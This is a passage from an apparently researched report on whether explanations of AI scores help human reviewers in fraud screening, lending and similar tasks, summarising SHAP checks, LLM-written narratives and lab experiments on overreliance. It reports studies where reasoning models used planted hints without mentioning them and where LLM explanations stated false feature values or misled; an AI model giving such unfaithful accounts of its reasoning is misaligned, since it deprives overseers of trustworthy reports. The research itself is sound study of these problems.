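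Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. Six other students could ask for explanations broken down by features such as race and gender, and only one trusted the model. None of the students decided any bail cases, so the study measures willingness to approve a model, not the quality of decisions made with it. A bad explanation also doesn't always sway people. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), people guessed ages from photographs with an AI's help, and even random heat maps shown as explanations had no significant effect on their accuracy or trust.

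### Language models that describe another model's score

A bank can ask a language model to write its reasons in prose, but the result depends heavily on what the language model is given. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loans from the American lender LendingClub. Two credit models had estimated each borrower's risk of default. When given a ranking of the features behind each estimate, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 answers, which changed "2 years" to "2 months" in a feature name.

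Without the ranking, the language models did little better than chance. Geng and colleagues gave them the borrower's details, the estimate and the loan's outcome, and asked for the four most important of 24 features. For the more accurate credit model, the language models' answers contained between 10% and 23% of SHAP's top four features, compared with an average of 17% for four features picked at random. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to between 20% and 38%.

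Newer language models would face the same obstacle, because one borrower's details and one probability don't show how the credit model combined those details. A language model can offer a general idea of why people default, which a loan officer would probably find convincing whether or not it had anything to do with the score.

Giving the language model SHAP values solves much of this problem and also makes the narrative checkable. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model extracts each feature's rank and direction from the narrative, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. When the researchers shuffled the SHAP values before generating narratives, the check flagged every resulting narrative, and it wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also checks the feature values and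 sends any errors back for correction.

Language models make mistakes when explaining decisions, even when they are given the SHAP values. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), five language models explained unfavourable decisions in credit, education and employment. The models made plausible but false statements about certain feature values. Because those values were more common in some social groups, those groups got less accurate explanations. A more faithful language model removed this gap.

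A different gap appeared when the researchers disclosed facts that the risk model had never used, such as the person's sex, race or age. The narratives then explained less, or sounded more negative, for groups that have faced discrimination or that stereotypes link with worse outcomes. Van den Bulck and colleagues intended the narratives for applicants, but if a loan officer read the same text before deciding, its tone could bring back information that the lender had deliberately kept out of the score.

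These checks all compare the narrative with SHAP, so they can't correct SHAP itself. The sentence "The new device added 30 points and the foreign address added another 30" would pass and mislead the analyst just as the list did. Comparing ranks, directions and values also can't detect an invented story, such as the account takeover in the narrative about the €412 tablet.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

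A language model can also judge a case and then give reasons for its judgment. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, estimate whether LendingClub borrowers would repay. They also asked each model whether each feature helps or hurts a borrower's chances, and checked the answers against SHAP values for 250 loans. All three models answered that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts, but SHAP showed that high ratios raised Gemma's estimated chance of repayment. For the lender's own risk grade, the stated and measured effects matched in all three models.

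The SHAP values were rough estimates. Running a language model thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so AlMarri and colleagues averaged over only four orders of features per loan. The plausibility of the SHAP results also didn't help in judging them. For LightGBM, a conventional model that predicted repayment better than any of the three language models, SHAP showed higher interest rates raising the predicted chance of repayment. The language models showed the opposite pattern, which most loan officers would find more sensible.

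Researchers can avoid relying on SHAP by planting a reason themselves. In a hint test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that an expert chose answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. The models often used a hint without mentioning it. When a model does this, it is strong evidence that the written reasoning left out a cause. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence that the reasoning is accurate, because the rest of it may still misstate how the model reached its answer.

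*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It tests whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what it will do when details of the case change, and finds that overall the explanations do help. But about 7% of explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For two very small open models, the figure was about 15%. In data on breast cancer recurrence, explanations were most likely to mislead when the researchers changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy, but no more likely than usual when they changed the most influential feature, the degree of malignancy. This kind of test can show that an explanation contains information about a model's behaviour, but not that it describes how the model reached its answer.

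Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, apply a similar idea to money-laundering alerts. Their system recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert, and cites evidence such as transactions, customer records and bank policies. To test the stated reasons, they remove an important piece of cited evidence and run the system again. A faithful system should stop citing that evidence and adjust its reasons or its recommendation. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

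| System | Citations that refer to real evidence | Appropriate response to removed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Retrieving evidence almost eliminated invented citations, but the system still often failed to respond properly when that evidence was removed. An investigator who opens a citation will nearly always find a real document and may wrongly conclude that the recommendation depended on it.

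The counterfactual checks in the last row change key facts of the alert and confirm that the recommendation and reasons change to match. They raised the removal score from 0.57 to 0.76, but some of that gain may come from screening the system's output with a test much like the one used to grade it. Torres and colleagues also worked mainly with synthetic alerts, because banks rarely release real ones, and real files may contain more conflicting evidence.

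## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

Even a perfectly faithful list of reasons may not improve a reviewer's decisions, and only experiments with people can show whether it does. In most of these experiments, researchers pay members of the public a few dollars each to take part through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The participants aren't investigators, but researchers can have hundreds of them decide the same cases, with known answers, while changing only one condition. Few fraud desks or hospitals could run such a test.

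### Seeing inside the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model multiplied either two or eight features, such as floor area, by fixed weights and added the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, so the participants who weren't shown the weights make a fair score-only condition.

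Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped people guess what it would predict for a new apartment, but it didn't help them use the predictions. On ordinary apartments, their price estimates differed from the model's by as much as those of participants who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Both groups' estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's.

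The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as large.

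The researchers suspected that people overlooked the apartment's odd layout because working through the weights overloaded them with information. When they added a note in a later experiment pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the gap between participants who saw the weights and those who didn't essentially disappeared. The equivalent on a fraud screen would be a warning that a payment is unlike most others, without any reason for its risk score.

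### More following, right or wrong

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked participants to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI classified 87% of the reviews correctly, while people working alone classified 51.1% correctly, which is about chance. Each condition had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged 20 reviews each. The explanation was a heat map that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the AI's verdict, and one group saw random words shaded instead.

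| Shown with the review | Followed AI when it was right | Followed AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict only | 65.1% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Verdict, random words shaded | 74.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Verdict, influential words shaded | 79.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Verdict, statement that the AI is 87% accurate | 81.1% | 69.8% | 74.6% |

The heat map explanation raised accuracy by 10.6 points over the verdict alone. Because a review is either real or fake, the gain *g* and the loss *h* can be read from how often participants followed the AI. The heat map raised that rate by 14.3 points when the AI was right (*g*) and by 14.1 points when it was wrong (*h*). With an AI that is right 87% of the time, the net effect is 0.87 × 14.3 − 0.13 × 14.1, or 10.6 points, which accounts for the whole improvement. If the same shifts held for an AI that was right 60% of the time, the improvement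 would shrink to 2.9 points, and at 50% it would almost disappear.

The explanation did little except persuade participants to follow the AI more often. Compared with random shading, the real explanation raised the rate at which they followed it by 4.9 percentage points when the AI was right and 8.2 points when it was wrong, although the second figure rests on far fewer reviews. Other details about the AI had a similar effect. Participants whom Lai and Tan falsely told that the AI was only 50% accurate followed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for those told nothing about its accuracy. The rate fell to 66.8% when participants were also told that this meant "5 out of 10 times".

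Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that nearly all earlier studies reporting gains from explanations had used an AI far better than the participants. They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a stronger baseline than a recommendation alone.

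On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation got 88%. Explanations produced no reliable gain in any of the three tasks, even when a person rather than a program had written or selected them. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

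For book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and began to discount it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of participants who answered LSAT questions.

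Participants' comments also help explain how highlighting can mislead. Among those who mentioned using explanations, 27% in the beer-review task and 32% in the book-review task said the highlights helped them read faster, but someone who skims for highlighted praise can easily miss a complaint in the last line.

### Where explanations reduced overreliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues got a different result with mazes, where people can check the AI's answer by tracing its route. Across five studies, 731 Prolific participants tried to identify the real exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the route drawn on the maze.

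The drawn route made no reliable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and appeared to raise accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference to how much effort the route saves. A small maze is easy to solve without it, while a large maze is slow to solve but its route is still fairly quick to trace.

They then varied how hard the explanation was to check while keeping its information the same. When they wrote the route out as a list of turns ("left, up, right"), people overrelied as much as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Participants also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

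These results contradict the idea that explanations always make people more compliant. But every wrong route passed through a wall by design, so participants had visible proof of each error. A list of reasons for a fraud score doesn't give investigators comparable proof when the score is wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

Fluent prose might persuade people more than shaded words, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tests how much its tone matters. The researchers asked 320 Prolific participants to judge whether a person earned above a threshold, or whether a student would pass a class, based on facts about them. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a narrative explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

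The researchers expected more persuasive narratives to make participants follow the AI's predictions more often and become less accurate. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups. Participants followed the AI most often when the narratives were neutral, and only then was there a clear increase over showing the prediction alone. The effect tapered off when the prose became extreme. In a further analysis, narratives appeared to increase how often participants followed wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. A bank therefore can't count on avoiding persuasion by telling a language model to write neutrally.

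The extreme narratives slowed participants down more than the recorded times show. The text appeared word by word, and timing began only when all of it was on the screen, so participants could do much of their reading before then.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing them one after the other. Twenty-seven master's students in science and engineering solved puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a specialised image model.

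| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, with no rise in confidence. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. Where the researchers could separate results by whether the AI was right, explanations left accuracy at 33.7% when it was wrong and moved it from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right, which gives no sign that students had become better at spotting errors. No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from spending more time on it.

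A second experiment with 100 students gave each person only one form of help. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI help solved 53.5% to 60.5%. Adding prose, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option made no reliable difference, though with 20 students in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The third experiment is the strongest counterexample to the general pattern. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six right.

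| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed AI when it was right | Found the right answer when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, students followed good advice more often and also recovered from bad advice more often, a combination that persuasion alone can't produce. They also beat the AI's 60%, but the experiment can't establish complementarity because no group worked unaided.

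Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose explanations helped here, but not in the visual puzzles, because an argument in words is easier to compare with a question in words than with a grid of shapes. That fits the maze results, since a student can check each step of the argument against the passage. But the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less. They came from Bansal and colleagues, who had kept them to two sentences, so the language model's explanations may have given students more to check.

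The result also rests on little data. Each group had only 20 students, and the AI was wrong on only four questions, so one especially revealing explanation could raise the recovery rate by many points. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, probably because one was copied by mistake. A larger experiment with more questions would be more useful than another attempt to explain why this one worked.

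### Deciding before seeing the AI

If explanations persuade people partly because they arrive before people have thought about a case, one remedy is to make people think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach, known as cognitive forcing. A system might ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, or delay the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance but also made people less willing to follow the AI when it was right. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

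That last finding suggests that if a fraud team chooses software by asking analysts which screen they prefer in a trial, it could pick the one on which they make more mistakes. Analysts who dislike a forcing step may also get round it, for instance by typing any answer to make the AI's appear.

The apartment experiments offer some indirect support for deciding first. In one, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 1,000 people estimate all twelve prices before telling them that a model existed. Participants who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments had. The researchers think that making an estimate first helped people notice the odd layouts. But they had also mixed the odd apartments in with the others instead of showing them last, which may explain part of the improvement.

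People can also become committed to their first answer. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage experiment, when the AI disagreed with a student, the student switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their initial confidence was at the lowest level and 35.9% if it was at the highest. This link remained after the researchers controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so confident people resist good advice as well as bad.

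Requiring analysts to decide before seeing the score takes more time, because they must do the full unaided work on every payment and then reconsider their answer. Bansal and colleagues point out that this may remove any speed advantage the AI was supposed to bring. A bank could limit the extra time by asking for a first answer on only a sample of payments, or only on large ones.

### Evidence in place of reasons

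Another approach is to give people source material and leave the reasoning to them. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, all 208 participants saw the AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open. One group saw only these, a second also read a written justification of the verdict, and a third also read an explanation of why the AI's certainty was higher or lower.

| Extra help | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened every document |
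|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People without prose opened more of the evidence, a difference too large to attribute to chance, and this presumably took them longer. They relied on the AI's verdict about as well as everyone else, with differences small enough to be chance. They rated their bare restatement of the verdict 3.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.8 and 3.9 for the two kinds of prose.

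The documents' location mattered a good deal. They opened inside the task window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, people clicked links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. A fraud analyst may likewise be more likely to check the delivery history if it opens beside the score than if it is in another system.

Since every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. The participants also never had to decide whether a claim was true, because they could ask for more research, an option that an analyst with a payment waiting doesn't always have.

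Google DeepMind's 2025 study *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* tested how people check factual claims in AI output with help from an AI assistant. Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise other AI systems. Participants relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The study also found that using the AI's rating for some claims and the human's for others, depending on the AI's confidence, was more accurate than using either alone.

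This last arrangement resembles a review band, except that the reviewer sees only the evidence. A bank using this design would send the €412 tablet payment to an analyst with the delivery records and purchase history, but withhold the 0.62 score and the reasons for it. The analyst would lose whatever the score could have contributed, so the bank would have to test whether better judgment made up for that.

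### Arguments for and against each option

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that supported more than one answer. They highlighted the words that supported each verdict, or gave an argument for each of the two LSAT answers the AI rated most likely. In one version, participants saw the second side only when the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy didn't rise, because a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Fewer participants rated the two-sided explanations useful than the one-sided ones.

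The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the AI's recommendation altogether, an approach called evaluative AI. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this approach with people reporting illegal posts. EU law requires online platforms to let users make such reports. The researchers showed 450 Prolific participants in Germany a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. To report a post, participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law it broke.

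One group of 150 saw a single recommended provision with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected, and the third worked without AI. Each participant with AI help got correct assistance on one illegal post and wrong assistance on the other. When the AI was wrong in the for-and-against version, it gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

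When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right provision 74.0% of the time if they saw arguments on both sides and 46.0% if they saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean that showing both sides raises accuracy by 28 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 4.7 points when the AI is right. Overall accuracy is therefore higher with both sides shown as long as the AI is right less than 28/(28 + 4.7), or 86%, of the time. In most review bands, the AI would be right much less often than that.

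The benefit was largest when the AI's error was subtle, such as proposing the law on incitement to crime when the post broke the law on hate speech. Participants caught completely irrelevant suggestions fairly well in either version. The quality of the reasons they wrote in their reports didn't improve, even though their choices did.

The two-sided version was also slower. On posts where the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds, against 204 with a recommendation.

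The cause of the gain is unclear, because the two-sided version both added arguments and removed the recommendation, and no participant saw a recommendation without a rationale. Bansal and colleagues kept the recommendation, added arguments for the other side and found no improvement in accuracy. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that removing the AI's answer may matter more than adding arguments. An experiment could settle this by comparing four groups who see only a recommendation, only arguments, both or neither.

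### From online participants to trained investigators

Experiments with online participants are well suited to showing that an effect exists. The hotel-review experiment randomly assigned participants to see random shading, so the shading must have caused most of the increase in how often they followed the AI. A habit this basic is unlikely to be entirely absent among professionals, but these percentages are a poor guide to how strong it is among them.

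One reason is that lay participants and experienced analysts differ in skill. Following the AI more often helps people who do no better than chance on hotel reviews, but it could make an experienced analyst less accurate, because more of the analyst's own judgments are already correct.

Participants in most lay experiments also lack the knowledge that would let a professional catch a mistake. They have the facts on the screen and some common sense, but they have never phoned a cardholder and don't know that a certain shop had a run of fraud last autumn. If explanations help experts mainly by exposing what the model has missed, an experiment on beer reviews has little chance of detecting that benefit. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to experts in fields such as medicine.

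Feedback probably biases the results the other way. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and so did the researchers who tested persuasive narratives. A fraud analyst may wait weeks for a customer's complaint, and may never learn that a blocked payment was legitimate. Participants who judged book reviews seem to have used feedback to learn when to ignore the AI. Without feedback, analysts could keep trusting a bad explanation for much longer.

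The effects of pay and workload are harder to judge. The maze experiment suggests that people check more when a correct answer is worth more to them, so investigators with a professional reputation at stake might overrely less than participants earning a few cents per case. But investigators also have queues of cases, which leave them less time to check.

These experiments test many people on few cases. Warren and colleagues used eight claims, and Bansal and colleagues used 20 LSAT questions and 50 reviews of each kind. A result that holds across hundreds of participants may still depend on a few memorable mistakes by the AI. An investigator sees thousands of cases, and the model's errors can change from month to month as fraudsters change their methods.

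## Laboratory experiments on lending decisions

In most experiments with lay participants, the explanation appeared automatically. A loan officer can often choose whether to open it, and may prefer not to if their bonus depends on repayment and the explanation could show that the model penalises borrowers for their race or sex. Lending experiments can therefore test whether people want explanations and what they do with unwelcome ones.

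### Choosing not to see the reasons

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked members of the public to act as loan officers for a private American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) gives the number of participants as 2,512. Each reviewed pairs of unemployed people who wanted to borrow $10,000 for living expenses, and saw details such as their income, family size, race and gender. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

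The plan registered in Chan (2025), *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, required participants to show they understood that their answers could be randomly selected to decide two real loan applications. Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the others earned $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to a summary by the research library Altiorem, *Preference for explainable AI*.

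*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they had the option. Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment wanted the prediction more than other participants did, but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants paid according to repayment earn the most by following the AI, and they can do so with a clear conscience as long as they don't know that it marked a borrower down for being Black or female. The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished when arbitrary details, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, replaced race and gender. It also shrank when the explanation was described as purely financial. This counts against the simpler interpretation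 that these participants already had the number they needed and saw no use for reasons, because they would then have skipped every kind of explanation.

Other participants disapproved of this avoidance. When they could cut the bonus of someone whose pay depended on loan repayment and who had accepted a biased recommendation, they deducted an average of 13.3% of that person's earnings. Altiorem reports that the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

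A real loan officer has more at stake than a dollar, including a job and perhaps a lawsuit, which could make the officer more or less likely to avoid the reasons behind a score. But a lender can easily remove the choice of whether to see the reasons by showing them by default. If officers have to press a button to see them, those with the strongest motive to ignore discrimination may be the least likely to press it.

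### When the reasons reveal discrimination

Some participants saw a SHAP explanation showing that race and gender had raised the high-risk borrower's score. This made them 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to approve both loans, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 26%. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy didn't explain the increase. They seem to have overridden the AI because they thought it was unfair, whether or not they thought it was wrong.

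Most participants still followed the AI, and those who overrode it may have cost the lender a lot of money. Across 100 pairs, the change adds about seven loans to borrowers whose default risk the AI puts above 90%. If the AI is right and the lender recovers nothing from a default, those loans lose about $67,000. If prejudice in the training data inflated the AI's estimate, the loss is smaller. A loan officer can't tell from the explanation whether the estimate is inflated, because it shows how much race moved the score but not whether it should have.

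Feature attributions are also a limited way to detect discrimination. A model that never receives a borrower's race can still penalise borrowers for it through postcode or employment history, and the attribution list will then name only those features. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can also hide a model's bias from SHAP and LIME. A language model's explanation of a score is mostly guesswork if it is written without the score's feature attributions. A lender would learn more about whether a model treats groups differently by comparing refusals and repayments across thousands of borrowers than by reading one list at a time.

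### Undervaluing a reason that would help

Chan ran another experiment without the fairness dilemma, in which participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid. The AI had labelled the loan high-risk, possibly because of the borrower's two-year gap in employment. Participants stated the most they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, and again stated the most they would pay for that answer.

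Learning about the certificate should make the explanation more valuable. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a correct prediction earns $1 and the label is equally likely to result from the gap or from heavy debts. Borrowers default 80% of the time in either case. But borrowers who spent the gap studying default only 20% of the time if the gap caused the label, and still 80% if debts did.

| What the participant knows | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
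|---|---|---|
| Label only | Default | 80% |
| Label and its cause | Default, whichever cause it is | 80% |
| Label and certificate | Either | 50% |
| Label, certificate and cause | Repayment if the gap, default if debts | 80% |

Before participants learn about the certificate, the explanation is worth nothing because it can't change the prediction. Afterwards, it raises the chance of being right from 50% to 80%, so it is worth 30 cents. But the price participants would pay fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through the logic.

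A fraud analyst could easily make the same mistake. An analyst who finds the note about the Lisbon customer's house move may feel that the question is settled and skip the list of reasons. But the note matters much more if the new address raised the score than if the device did, and the analyst can learn which only from the list. In theory, one of the main ways reasons could help reviewers is by letting them apply their private knowledge, so it is discouraging that people with such knowledge wanted the reasons less. The tutorial's effect suggests that training could correct some of this.

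### Helping applicants spot a wrong refusal

A refused borrower may also need to judge a credit decision to decide whether to challenge it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The researchers asked 8,860 British adults, recruited through Prolific, to imagine they were the applicant in five credit decisions and to accept or challenge each one. A simple decision tree, built from the FCA's credit files to predict missed payments, had assisted with the decisions.

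Two decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In the first refusal, the algorithm used a debt-collection record that the applicant didn't have. In the second, it relied entirely on debt-collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000 and low use of credit. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data the algorithm could have used, but not what it did with them. The table gives the share of participants who judged correctly with that list, and the difference in percentage points for each of the other three explanations.

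| Explanation | Wrong data | Relied on one factor | Ignored relevant facts | All five decisions | Confident they could challenge an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% | 72% |
| Factors used and their importance | +2 | −6 | −11 | −3 | +6 |
| The same, with data sources and averages | +2 | −6 | −15 | −4 | +4 |
| The same, with the decision rule | 0 | −18 | −20 | −7 | +4 |

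Learning more about how the algorithm worked made people more confident but less accurate at judging its wrong decisions. It did not make them better at judging the two correct decisions, which more than 90% of every group accepted.

A list of the factors used helped people only when the data was wrong. As theory predicts, it helped them notice a debt record that wasn't theirs, but the gain was only two points, compared with losses of six and eleven points on the two errors of logic. If those two errors are equally common, the list does more good than harm only when more than about 80% of a lender's wrongful refusals come from bad data.

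Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had been followed but forgot to ask whether it made sense. The clearest support comes from adding a decision rule to an otherwise identical explanation, which lowered the share of people who caught the reliance on one factor from 71% to 59%. One such rule, printed in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), accepts anyone with no debt-collection accounts and no late payments in the past two years. People can easily confirm that an applicant fails such a rule, and doing so feels like checking the decision.

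The cause of the losses from the other explanations is less certain. Everyone saw the applicant's full profile, but only the simplest explanation repeated the facts that the algorithm had ignored. Some of its advantage may come from showing the £280,000 income twice. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any explanation is better than none. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a much higher share than a working lender could tolerate. That high error rate favours whichever explanation makes people most suspicious.

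### Four styles of explanation in a loan task

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) included a score-only condition. Its 288 Prolific participants, most with little experience of lending, accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI. The score-only group saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its general accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation: a SHAP chart, three similar past applications, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals.

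No explanation produced a gain in accuracy that met the threshold the researchers had set in advance. SHAP charts and counterfactuals came closest. Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret, because the comparison group had no AI, so the gain could have come from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

In a further exploratory analysis, counterfactuals looked more promising. They appeared to raise accuracy when the AI was wrong (by 0.87 in the log-odds of a correct answer) and to make almost no difference when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts, another sign that people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation helps. The experiment had about 48 people per group and only three wrong recommendations, so the result needs repeating before a lender acts on it.

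The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. Participants followed correct recommendations 85% to 90% of the time when its confidence was high, and 44% to 71% of the time when it was low. They also followed one high-confidence but wrong recommendation 85% of the time. Across the eight cases they averaged 52% correct. They would have reached 62.5% by always following the AI, which was right in five of the eight. Its accuracy on these cases was far below the advertised 83% because Cau and Spano deliberately included a higher share of errors than usual, similar to what a review band would contain.

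### What people learn from the reasons

Explanations may also affect decisions made without any AI. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned* with 607 Prolific participants, using a game that resembles lending. An investor sees ten traits of a borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and gender, and either keeps ten units of money or gives them to the borrower. The investor doubles the money if the borrower repays and loses it all otherwise. Real people made the borrowers' choices in an earlier study.

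Participants first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 with an AI that predicted repayment and was right about 70% of the time. For half of them, coloured bars from LIME also showed how much each trait had counted for or against the borrower. Finally, they decided about the first ten borrowers again, with no AI. They didn't learn how any investment had turned out until the experiment ended.

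While the AI was present, people who saw the bars were about five percentage points less likely to follow a prediction of repayment than those who saw only the prediction. They also changed how they weighed the traits, roughly as the bars suggested, giving more weight to competitiveness, patience and gender, which had the longest bars, and less to agreeableness, which the bars marked as unimportant.

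Some of this persisted after the AI was removed, but unevenly. Participants more readily absorbed explanations that fitted their existing beliefs, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. The effect also depended on how accurate participants thought the AI was.

People who saw bars marking being male as evidence against repayment relied more on gender themselves, which complicates the use of explanations to detect discrimination. In Chan's experiment, by contrast, reasons that revealed a penalty for race and gender led some people to resist it. The difference may be that Chan's participants were deciding real applications in which the penalty fell on groups that have long faced discrimination, while a bar against men in an investment game looks like useful information about repayment. A loan officer who reads hundreds of such lists could either resist the penalties they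 reveal or adopt them.

Learning from the model has another drawback, even if the model is fair. A reviewer helps most by catching the model's mistakes, but an officer who has adopted the model's weights will tend to make the same mistakes and so be less useful as a check on it.

### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

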